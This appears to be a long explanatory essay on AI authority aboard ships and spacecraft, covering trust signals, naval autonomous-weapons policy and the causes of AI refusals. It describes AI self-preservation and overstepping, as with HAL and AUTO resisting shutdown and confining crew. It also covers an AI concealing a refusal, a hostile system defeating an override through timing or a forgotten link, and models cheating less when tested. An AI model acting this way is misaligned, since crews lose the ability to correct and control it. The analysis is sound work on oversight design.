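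A commander can also have the right to use force without carrying a weapon. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority and responsibility of the Space Shuttle commander* (2011) gave the commander "absolute authority" to keep order and to protect the people, the Shuttle and its payload by any reasonable and necessary means, "including the use of physical force". SpaceRef reported that NASA set out to repeal the regulations that no longer served a purpose and to amend those that applied to Orion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority and responsibility of the NASA Commander* now gives the commander of a NASA spacecraft the same power over everyone aboard.

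The commander may take whatever action is necessary to protect the spacecraft, which would include switching off a computer. But the commander also needs a switch, and the space station's crew had none for Nauka's thrusters.

### Showing trust, earning it and delegating

A commander who gives up a weapon shows trust by accepting a risk, but this is not evidence that the other side deserves that trust.

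An AI that gives up a weapon or a means of controlling the ship offers evidence that it is trustworthy. The crew then have to judge how strong that evidence is, and it may be worthless.

A navy that lets a combat system fire is delegating a task. It needs to know how well the system performs and how to stop it, but it does not need to believe the system has good intentions. People often call this "trusting the machine with a weapon", which makes delegation sound like a favorable judgment of the machine's character.

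### When trusting pays

Suppose that another party acts in good faith with probability *p*. Trusting it brings a gain *G* if it does and a loss *L* if it does not, both measured against not trusting it at all. On average, trusting brings *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain and the loss are equal, trusting is worthwhile when good faith is more likely than bad. On a crewed vessel they are seldom equal, since trusting the other party might gain the officer of the watch a night's sleep but lose the ship. With a gain of *G* = 1 and a loss of *L* = 99, the probability of good faith, *p*, must exceed 0.99. A commander who is 98% sure of the other party is not sure enough, because over a hundred such decisions the expected gains are 98 and the expected losses are 198.

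The commander can improve this by finding evidence that raises *p* or by reducing *L*. A surrendered weapon might help with either.

### When a concession counts as evidence

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people sometimes gain by weakening themselves. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve wants to release his victim but expects the victim to go to the police. The victim promises not to, but the kidnapper can't believe the promise because the victim will have no reason to keep it once free. Schelling suggests that the victim give the kidnapper something to use against him, such as proof of a crime the victim has committed. The kidnapper can then believe the promise, because he could expose the crime if the victim broke it.

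Schelling's victim changes his own incentives, whereas Michael Spence, another economist, studied how people reveal a quality they already have. In his 1973 model of the job market, employers can't see how able an applicant is. They can learn this from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able applicants find the degree harder to get.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied this reasoning to rival states in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, a costly signal reveals good intentions because an untrustworthy party would lose too much by imitating it. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade the West would have wanted to keep those tanks, but it could have talked about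 peace without giving anything up.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, measures how much a signal is worth. If good-faith parties make a concession at rate *a* and bad-faith parties make it at rate *b*, then after seeing the concession the probability of good faith is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The table starts from even odds, *p* = 0.5.

| Good-faith parties who make the concession | Bad-faith parties who make it | Probability of good faith afterwards |
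|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.99 |

If trustworthy and untrustworthy parties are equally likely to hand over a weapon, the handover gives the commander no evidence of trustworthiness, however moving the gesture is. If 90% of trustworthy parties and 30% of untrustworthy ones would do it, a handover raises the probability that the party is trustworthy from 0.5 to 0.75, still far below the 0.99 the commander needs. At those same rates, not handing over the weapon lowers it to 0.125 instead.

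Several modest concessions could together be strong evidence of good faith. If parties acting in good faith make a given concession 90% of the time and parties acting in bad faith make it 30% of the time, each concession triples the odds of good faith. Five of them would turn even odds into 243 to 1, but only if they are independent. They rarely are, because the same party decides on all five, and if it has concluded that the first is worth faking, it will probably fake the others.

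### An AI that controls the air

Suppose a general AI model runs a spacecraft's air supply, doors and engines, and also controls the lock on a cabinet with a pistol in it. It offers to give the commander the only key. Neither a well-intentioned model nor a hostile one would lose anything by this, because a hostile one could still shut off the air. Both would make the offer about equally often, so the commander should not trust the AI more for making it. The commander should still take the key, because someone aboard might misuse the pistol.

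A concession by the AI is evidence of good intentions only if it gives up something a hostile system would need. The best candidate is an override that lets the crew cut the AI off from the air, doors and engines without going through its software. A hostile system has a strong reason to object to this or ask for an exception. A well-meaning one has less, though it might fairly point out that a panicking crew could cut off their own air.

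The override also reduces the expected loss, which matters more than the signal. Suppose a successful override prevents the whole loss and the override works a fraction *r* of the time. The expected loss from bad faith then falls from *L* to (1 − *r*)*L*. If the override works nine times in ten, a loss of 99 falls to 9.9, and the commander needs *p* to exceed 0.91. If it works 99 times in 100, the loss falls to 0.99, and a *p* of 0.5 is just enough. This is a far bigger change than any plausible gesture could produce, and it doesn't depend on why the AI agreed or whether anyone asked it.

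Engineers should therefore fit the override before launch rather than wait for the AI to offer it. The AI's acceptance then isn't evidence that it can be trusted, because it had no choice, but the crew are still better off having the override than that evidence.

But an override that works in 99 drills out of 100 could do much worse against a hostile system. Unlike a random fault, a hostile system could wait until the override is least likely to work, such as when the one person trained to use it is asleep. It might also reach the valves through a maintenance link that nobody remembered to disconnect. The people who test the override should therefore try to defeat it.

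It is also hard to treat anything a general model gives up as a costly signal. Spence's applicants put effort into their degrees, and Gorbachev gave up tanks, but it is unclear what a model loses by making a concession. Developers can train a model to offer concessions, in which case the offer is evidence about the training. A model might also make the offer because it recognises that its good faith is being tested, much as Fable 5.2 cheated less on a task labelled as a benchmark.

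### Whether the other side returns the gesture

People often repay trust even when they gain nothing by it, so a commander who shows trust first might hope for good behaviour in return. Economists study this with the trust game. In the version that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995, two anonymous strangers each received $10. The first could send any part of it to the second, and the experimenters tripled whatever was sent. The second could then return some of the money or keep it all.

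Thirty of the 32 first players trusted the second player with some money. A first player who expected the second to be purely selfish, and so to return nothing, would have sent nothing. First players sent $5.16 on average and got $4.66 back, so they lost an average of $0.50.

In 2011, Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin pooled 162 versions of the trust game, with more than 23,000 participants. First players sent about half of their money, which was then tripled, and second players returned about 37% of what they received, or roughly $1.11 for every dollar sent. People do reciprocate, but a gain of 11 cents on the dollar doesn't justify risking a ship, where one betrayal could wipe out the gains from 99 acts of good faith.

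An experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, published in 2003, comes closer to laying down a weapon. Some first players could threaten to fine a second player who returned less than requested. Second players returned about 30% of the tripled money when they faced the threat, about 41% in games without fines, and about 48% when the first player could have made the threat but chose not to. For the same reason, a human crew may well cooperate more willingly with a commander who leaves the pistol in the locker.

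Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2021) had people play the trust game and several similar games with either a person or an AI. The participants expected the AI to cooperate as much as a person would, but they were more willing to take advantage of it when it did. The commander needs to know how an AI would respond to a person's trust, which these results don't show.

Chengxing Xie, Canyu Chen and colleagues (2024) had language models play the game and found that GPT-4, then a leading model, sent money much as people do. But they mainly studied the models as first players, the money existed only as words in a prompt, and those models are now several generations old. None of these experiments, with people or with AI, involved a weapon or put anybody in danger.

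A simpler objection to the commander's gesture is that the pistol never threatened the AI, so laying it down gives up nothing the AI has reason to care about. To make a real sacrifice, the commander would have to surrender the override, the one thing aboard that the crew must keep.

### Letting a warship fire by itself

Navies have let machines fire from crewed ships for decades because missiles are fast, without any gesture of trust on either side. In January 2024, the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx, a radar-aimed, rapid-fire gun, to shoot down a Houthi missile that had reportedly come within a mile of the ship. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers a mile in five seconds. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a naval training text, describes the Phalanx as the final defence against anti-ship missiles, with automatic and manual modes.

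*Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines data from a ship's sensors and assigns weapons to threats. The system can recommend an engagement to the operators. In automatic mode, it fires the weapons itself, jams an incoming missile's radar, or launches chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses the radar.

Aegis, the main combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, works on a larger scale. Its radar can track more than 100 targets, and the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes it as a total weapon system "from detection to kill". The crew control it largely through doctrine statements, rules that set automatic actions for targets that meet given conditions. A statement might cover any unidentified object approaching from a certain direction, above a certain speed and below a certain height.

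Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, watched crews train on Aegis for his book *Army of None* (2018). He writes that the crew can choose how much of an engagement to automate. At the manual end, a person has to act before a missile leaves the ship. In Auto-Special mode, Aegis fires at anything that meets the criteria in the doctrine statement unless somebody stops it. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) lists the modes differently, and the Navy may have changed them since, but both books describe a range from manual to automatic firing.

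Scharre also describes a fire inhibit switch that a sailor operates with a key. In one position, it breaks the connection to the missiles, so none can launch whatever the software commands. Missiles can have a real off switch, unlike a ship's steering, because a missile that stays in its tube is safe. Not launching it may still leave the ship in danger.

The formula for trust also helps explain when a captain would choose automatic fire. Here *p* is the chance that an object matching the doctrine statement really is an enemy missile. Near a civilian airport in peacetime, holding fire carries almost no risk and a mistake could destroy an airliner, so *p* would have to be very close to 1. When more missiles are coming than the crew can deal with one by one, holding fire could mean losing the ship. If *G* and *L* are then about equal, even odds would justify firing. The law of war is stricter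 than this calculation because it requires commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

People can still make bad decisions when the choice is left to them. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the captain ordered the launch during a gun battle with Iranian boats. The inhibit switch did not prevent the launch, because the people who could have used it believed they were under attack.

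Aegis and Phalanx follow rules and settings that people prepared in advance, so their long service is poor evidence about general AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the US military is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general models) within autonomous weapons. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. This judgement is unusually frank because his company makes these models, but it applies to the technology at the time and may not hold for long.

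### What American policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. If operators can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, the weapon is "operator-supervised" but still autonomous. An Aegis ship in Auto-Special, with a sailor at the inhibit switch, appears to be operator-supervised.

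*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) relates these levels to the more familiar phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop". A person in the loop has to choose the target, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene.

The directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define what level is appropriate or require a person in the loop. This gives the military a lot of discretion. Some other provisions are firmer. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request an operator's input before continuing. Its displays must also make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. A similar display for steering could have helped the McCain's sailors, but the directive covers only weapons.

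Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. The directive also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed vessel against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle themselves, as long as the weapons target equipment, such as missiles, and not people. A similar exemption covers uncrewed vessels. Fast defensive fire is thus the part of naval combat that the Pentagon is most willing to delegate, partly because there may be a crew to protect.

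This policy is due for revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June 2026 and yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the new version should also treat the software that selects targets as part of the weapon. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 text as the latest. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump’s AI mandate*, still treated the update as pending in the week of the September deadline. No new text appears to have been published since, so the 2023 version is the best available guide to current policy.

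The memorandum also affects who may hold an override. It directs the military to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that its forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. It also calls for systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". Both requirements can be met if the commander, not the manufacturer, holds the override. This makes sense for a warship, since a supplier ashore might cut off the ship's defences during an attack.

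Congress may add its own rules. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would stress human judgement and responsibility. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technology.

### What "human involvement" commits a government to

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi apparently went further in 2026. On 20 November, after the two met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to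 keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Much depends on what "involved" means. An officer who approves each shot is involved. Arguably, so is a sailor who stands by with the key to the inhibit switch, or an officer who wrote the doctrine statement hours before the attack and is asleep when it happens. The loosest reading would require no change from either navy, but the strictest would require both to give up automatic defence against missiles that arrive in seconds, which no navy is likely to do.

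The day after Bessent spoke, a United Nations conference in Geneva ended without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

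The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left its legal force undecided until the text is ready. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The experts' text would be useful to a ship's captain only if it settled whether a doctrine statement and a sailor with a key amount to meaningful human control.

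## What it means for an AI to refuse a command

A sailor with the key to a fire inhibit switch can stop software from acting. A commander may also face the opposite problem, when software doesn't carry out an order.

An AI system refuses a command when it openly declines to carry it out and leaves people free to override it. Openness matters because if a navigation system confirms a turn but then holds its course, the officer has no reason to take the wheel. A loose cable that stops an order from arriving is not a refusal, because the system never declined the order. But the two can look much the same from the bridge, and the crew may have only minutes to tell which has happened.

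### Six causes that can look alike

Suppose the master orders a turn to starboard and the ship holds its course.

| Cause | What the crew would see | Check that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | No turn and no reason, perhaps an equipment alarm | Find out from the log whether the order arrived and whether the system tried to carry it out |
| A command outside design limits | A message that the turn is too sharp for the ship's speed, while a gentler turn works | Compare the speed with the approved limit, using a second instrument |
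| A safety or legal rule | A message that the turn would break a collision rule or enter a closed area | Look up the rule and confirm that it applies here |
| Doubt about who is giving the order | The order works from one console but not another, or the system requests proof of identity | Confirm who is giving the order and which station has control |
| Obedience to another authority | The ship keeps following an instruction from someone else | List every active instruction, with its author and date |
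| The system's own judgement | An argument about consequences, with no limit, rule or instruction behind it | Rule out the other five, then test whether different facts change the decision |

Rule-based software can produce the first five, but the last needs something like a general AI model.

Manawanui's autopilot was still following an earlier instruction, and the McCain's helmsman was at a station that no longer controlled the steering, but both crews assumed a fault. Both cases belong further down the table, and the checks listed there would have taken seconds.

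A refusal at a design limit should rarely be a surprise. IMO wants each autonomous system to detect whether it is still within its design range, and to alert people when a critical system is about to leave it. The MASS Code also calls for ships to keep logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. These logs help investigators, but an officer with three minutes to respond needs to see the reason for the refusal on the screen.

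The causes of a refusal can also combine. A faulty speed sensor can cause a correctly working limit to block a safe turn, so the crew have to check the reading as well as the limit. Trained perception software can cause a similar problem. If it mistakes glare on the water for a boat, the system may reject a turn under the collision regulations. The log will show that the rule was applied correctly, so someone has to look outside to find the error.

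The system's own judgement is the hardest cause to confirm. A general model can explain a refusal fluently, but it generates that explanation like any other text and may omit what actually caused the decision. A better check is to test a copy of the model repeatedly in the same situation with one thing changed. Suppose the copy refuses to make the turn in 18 of 20 runs when its instructions include a company order to save fuel, and in 2 of 20 when they don't. The company's order is then the likely cause, whatever reason the model gave. An engineer would have to run this test afterwards, because the crew on the bridge wouldn't have time for 40 runs.

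### Refusals that designers build in

Several provisions of the MASS Code describe what amounts to a refusal. Under section 16.4.1, a voyage plan must pass checks by both the master and the navigation system, but IMO does not specify what happens if it passes only the master's. The natural reading is that the system refuses to run the plan and reports why. The master can then correct the plan or override the system and navigate by other means.

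When an AI refuses a master's command, either of them may be right. For example, a ship may need 12 metres of water, and its master may plan to cross a bank where the chart shows 11.5. A system that compares only those two numbers will refuse. But charts normally show the depth at a very low tide, so a master who crosses with three metres of tide will have 14.5 metres of water, 2.5 more than the ship needs. The system would be right to refuse if the master had mistyped a position and drawn the route across a headland.

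The reason for a refusal matters because most refusals could be mistaken even if the check is good. Suppose five plans in every 1,000 are unsafe, and the check catches all five but wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones. It then rejects about 20 safe plans as well, so four refusals in five are wrong. A master who sees only "plan rejected" will soon learn to ignore the message. If the message also shows the two depths that led to the rejection, the master can decide within a minute whether the refusal is right.

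Section 12.4.3 covers security failures at a remote operations centre. If attackers take over the centre, the ship has to stop obeying it. IMO calls for early detection of the breach and a separate mechanism that safely isolates the centre and shuts down its communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state, or someone takes control from elsewhere, possibly aboard the ship. Contact with the centre resumes only after someone confirms it is secure again.

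A false detection would cut off the legitimate operators, and an attacker might provoke one. An operator ashore could not tell a justified isolation from a mistaken one, so the centre needs another way to reach the ship and prove who is calling. A crewed vessel has an advantage over an uncrewed one because its master is aboard and can take over.

Other refusals in the Code are more routine. A ship should accept data only from authenticated sources, and a console that does not have control should not be able to steer. Machinery should not start autonomously or by remote command while an authorised person is working on it. This protects an engineer whom the operator ashore may not be able to see.

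All of these refusals follow from conditions that people can write down and approve in advance, so they are a poor precedent for letting a general model decline an order because it disagrees. Whether that kind of refusal is ever justified is a separate question.

### How Viking Sky lost its engines

A protection system can work as designed and still endanger the ship. On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky was crossing Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast, in a storm. Diesel generators powered its propulsion motors. A diesel engine needs pressurized oil to keep its moving parts from grinding together, so an automatic system stops the engine if the oil pressure falls too low.

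Viking Sky's oil tanks were low, and as the ship pitched and rolled, the pipes that drew oil from them sucked in air. The protection systems shut down all three running generators, according to *NSIA report into Viking Sky investigation published*, by the marine surveyors' institute IIMS. Cruise Industry News' *Viking Sky Report* (2019) says the engines stopped within 19 minutes of each other. The ship lost propulsion and steering with 1,374 people aboard, and *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), by Norway's accident investigators, NSIA, estimates that it came within a ship's length of running aground.

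The decision to stop was correct given what the protection systems measured, because the oil pressure was too low. But the systems measured only the condition of the engines and had no information about the rocks.

It is not clear that the engines should have kept running. Without oil pressure, they might have powered the ship for a few more minutes and then been wrecked. Because they stopped in time, the crew could refill the tanks and restart the engines, so the shutdown may have helped to save the ship as well as endangering it. For such conflicts, SOLAS already requires automation that is about to stop a ship's propulsion to warn the officer of the watch in time to assess the situation, and to let that officer intervene unless doing so would soon destroy the machinery. An engine without oil arguably falls under this exception, which resembles NASA's exception for dangerous handovers.

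That makes the warning more important, and on Viking Sky the warnings were easy to miss. NewsInEnglish.no (2019) reports that low-oil alarms sounded between 4:00 and 9:04 that morning, each clearing within seconds. No more sounded until 13:37, shortly before the first engines shut down. Investigators found that two generators had given low-level alarms during the voyage, although the Norwegian Maritime Authority's early notice, *Supply of lubrication oil in heavy weather*, had stated that no level alarm went off before the ship entered Hustadvika. Humpert reported for the shipping news site gCaptain that the engine control room had registered around 200 alarms before the power failed, only four of them for low oil. The crew acknowledged those four but added no oil.

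They also lacked the known limit and the trustworthy reading that a check against a design limit requires. The tanks were 28% to 40% full, and the engine manufacturer recommended 68% to 70%, but nobody had given the crew instructions on the correct level. Engineers on a sister ship had asked the manufacturer in 2016 and got no clear answer, because the shipyard had designed the tanks. NSIA also found the remote level gauges inaccurate and unreliable.

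About 1,000 alarms sounded in the first ten seconds after the blackout, and nothing distinguished the urgent ones from the trivial ones. The crew took 14 minutes to start refilling the tanks, ten more to restart and connect the first generator, and another 15 to get both propulsion motors working. They had practised blackouts, but never without a standby generator, and the ship's fourth generator had been out of service since before the ship left Tromsø. A single message with the low oil warning and the time left would have helped them more than all the alarms.

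In its *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*, the Norwegian Maritime Authority agrees that too little oil caused the blackout but rejects some of the investigators' conclusions and recommendations.

### HAL and the WALL-E autopilot

Cases from fiction are harder because the computers in them can choose. In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft with two astronauts awake and three more in hibernation. HAL reports an antenna fault, but the two waking astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, cannot find one. They suspect that HAL is malfunctioning and discuss disconnecting it. HAL then kills Poole and the hibernating crew and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship, saying the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it".

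If HAL is telling the truth, it is acting on its own judgement of what is best. The film leaves its motive open, but in Arthur C. Clarke's novels the cause is conflicting orders. HAL's designers built it to report information accurately, but officials on Earth ordered it to hide the mission's true purpose from the crew. Killing the crew would let HAL keep the secret without lying.

In the novels, an outside authority created the conflict, and HAL's own judgement settled it in a monstrous way. Bowman and Poole could not have diagnosed this, because they would have needed to list every active instruction, and the decisive one was secret. A commander who isn't allowed to see all of a system's orders can't tell whether it is malfunctioning or obeying someone else.

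An early draft of the story had a much milder computer, called Athena. It refused to let Bowman leave the ship to recover a drifting antenna, citing a directive against leaving the ship unattended. This refusal was based on a rule. Bowman knew the cause at once and could get past it by modifying Athena's program, though the antenna drifted further away while he did so.

In *WALL-E* (2008), set in 2805, an autopilot called AUTO steers the starliner Axiom, whose passengers descend from people who fled a polluted Earth. When a probe brings back a living plant, the captain wants to go home. AUTO refuses because 695 years earlier, in 2110, the head of the company that built the ship concluded that Earth was too toxic to save and recorded a secret order not to return.

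The man who gave the order is long dead, and the plant shows that his reason for it no longer holds. AUTO dismisses the plant as irrelevant because it is obeying an order, not judging for itself whether Earth is safe. If it were judging for itself, new evidence about Earth should change its answer. As it is, only someone with the authority to cancel the order could do that, and AUTO does not accept that the captain has this authority. A standing instruction on a real ship should therefore carry an expiry date and the name of someone who can withdraw it.

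### Refusal and resistance

HAL and AUTO go beyond refusing commands and resist, which means acting to stop people from overriding, correcting or shutting down the system. HAL locks Bowman out of the ship. AUTO has the plant stolen before the captain can use it and later confines him to his quarters.

Whether an AI has refused or resisted depends on what the crew can still do afterwards, not on the AI's reason for acting, because any of the causes that involve a decision can lead to either. A navigation system that declines a plan but lets the officer take the wheel and steer has refused. If it keeps control of the rudder after the officer takes the wheel, it has resisted, even if its route was the safer one.

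Concealing a refusal counts as resistance because people can't correct what they don't know about. A system that pretends to comply or reports a false fault stops the officer from overriding it as effectively as locking the controls would. Delay is harder to classify, because asking the officer once to confirm a dangerous order is good practice, but asking four times while the ship passes the last safe place to turn has the same effect as keeping control.

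A lockout that engineers install on purpose differs from an AI's resistance because people with the authority to do so chose it, limited it and wrote it down before the flight. NASA allows software to keep control when a handover would itself cause a catastrophe, and the crew then have no more say than Bowman had at the airlock. If a general model invented a similar exception for itself during the voyage, that would be resistance, even if it had good reasons.

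*Can Artificial Intelligence be trusted?* (Shahbakhsh, 2025), written for shipping readers, reports that general AI models have sometimes tried to disable human oversight in artificial tests. Those tests did not involve ships.

### What developers ask of their models

Three developers have published rules for their general models that cover both declining a task and accepting shutdown. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves the most room for the model's own judgement. Claude may decline, as a conscientious objector, a task that it judges sufficiently unethical. It may raise concerns or propose an alternative, but it should not deceive people, sabotage the work or resist shutdown. Anthropic adds that even a refusal can be unsafe if the model uses it as leverage, as an AI would if it refused to dock a ship until the master changed the next day's route.

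OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on who gave the instruction. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's requests. The model should decline instructions that conflict with a higher level, and should say so openly instead of passing off weaker work as its best. It should not pursue goals of its own, such as evading shutdown.

*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft had said it would put human control ahead of maximum capability. The company's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, takes the same position. According to the magazine THE Journal, it requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task if they can finish it only by working around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans a revised version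 for 2027.

All three companies would accept some refusals but not resistance to shutdown. This is what the developers intend, but a model may behave differently.

None of the three wrote its rules for ships, and one difficulty that would appear quickly is rank. If a shipping company set up a general model and the master gave it orders, the company would normally be what OpenAI calls the developer and Anthropic calls the operator, and the master would be a user. By default, both Anthropic and OpenAI give the company's instructions more weight than the user's. At sea, however, the master has overriding authority on safety, even against the company. The company can fix this by instructing the model to put the master first on safety, but if it forgets, the model could, like AUTO, follow an absent owner against the captain on board.

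The other difficulty is that these rules treat stopping as safe. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or otherwise compromised the people it answers to, Anthropic wants it to withdraw its help and become passive, without resisting shutdown. The IMO has a ship respond to a compromised control centre in a similar way, except that the ship also enters a fallback state or passes control to someone else. If the model became passive with the rudder hard over, the ship would go in circles. Separate equipment therefore has to hold a safe course when the model stops, so that the model never has a good reason to ask for a delay before shutdown.

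## Whether a ship's AI should ever be allowed to refuse

Supporters of letting a ship's AI refuse orders argue that commanders make mistakes, that the software sometimes has information they lack, and that there may be no time to persuade them. They conclude that the software should sometimes act against orders. Each premise is true on some occasions, but a standing permission to refuse would also apply when the commander is right. The argument therefore also depends on the software being able to tell these occasions apart well enough, and most of the disagreement is about whether it can.

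### When the software knows better

The crew that mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655 acted despite more accurate information in the ship's Aegis system, which had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing. Software allowed to hold fire might have prevented the launch, although a climbing track alone would not have shown that the aircraft was an airliner.

Trainers already teach guide dogs to refuse a blind handler's order to go forward when a car is coming. Roboticists call this intelligent disobedience, and Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that machines working with people should be capable of it too. She draws on a five-step model she developed with Peter Stone. The machine keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety, and works out what the current order is meant to achieve. It then infers how the person plans to achieve it, checks that plan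 against both goals, and mediates if it finds a conflict. Mediating can mean asking a question, proposing another plan or, if necessary, overriding the order.

Suppose a master orders more speed to reach a lock before it closes. The software infers that the master plans to cross a shallow bank, where a faster ship sits lower in the water and might touch bottom. It proposes a deeper route that still reaches the lock in time. Inferring the plan is probably the hardest step, because if the master never meant to cross the bank, the software will object to a danger that doesn't exist.

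*Sorry, I Can't Do That*, an earlier paper by Briggs and Scheutz, describes a robot they built that could reject an order and explain why. The robot considered whether it knew how to carry out the order, whether it could do so now, whether the speaker had the standing to give the order, and whether obeying would break a rule. In a demonstration, a small robot declined to walk off the edge of a table, then agreed once the person promised to catch it. A ship's master could work with refusals like that because new information can reverse them.

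*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation mathematically. A leader proposes actions, and a follower who can see which ones are harmful obeys or blocks them. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless one. If a safe path to the goal exists, the pair reaches the goal when both play optimally. If no safe path exists, they can end up in a "safety trap", in which the follower keeps preventing harm and the leader never reaches the goal.

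Two of the model's assumptions fail at sea. It assumes that the follower always recognises harm correctly, though Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real systems make mistakes. It also assumes that blocking an action leaves everything as it was. That is roughly true for a handler waiting on a kerb, but a ship moving at 15 knots travels a quarter of a nautical mile in the minute after its AI refuses to turn.

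### Saving pilots who cannot respond

Some fighter aircraft already carry software that takes control when there is too little time to persuade the pilot to act. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts an aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It works even if the pilot is unconscious, and Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how it saved an F-16 pilot who had passed out during a training manoeuvre. Pilots can also override the system, according to Defence Blog.

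The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. If both figures are right, Auto GCAS could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

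This is an excellent record, but it mostly supports letting a system act without orders rather than refuse them. Recovering from a dive when the pilot is unconscious doesn't override an order, and a conscious pilot who wants to keep descending can cancel the recovery. The danger is also unusually clear, because the terrain is fixed and mapped, and pilots almost never intend to hit it.

Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment, when few pilots would disagree with it, because a fighter recovers within seconds. A large ship may need a mile or more to turn or stop, so its software would have to act while the master still had several reasonable choices and another ship on a collision course might still turn. A ship's equivalent would therefore make more unwanted interventions, unless its designers limited it to obvious dangers such as a charted rock dead ahead.

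### Two crashes from one design

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show what can happen when the software is wrong. The aircraft's flight-control software included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on only one sensor, although the aircraft had two.

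In October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots repeatedly adjusted the tail the other way, but this stopped MCAS "only temporarily" before it pushed the nose down again (Fortune, 2018). In the final dive, the aircraft fell about 5,000 feet in 20 seconds, and all 189 people aboard died. Indonesia's investigators concluded that the aircraft's design and certification "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control" (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). They also found errors by the airline's pilots and mechanics (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

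Just over four months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian finding that "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs were the most probable cause. American investigators agreed that MCAS had played a part but argued, according to FlightGlobal, that the crew could have saved the aircraft by following existing procedures.

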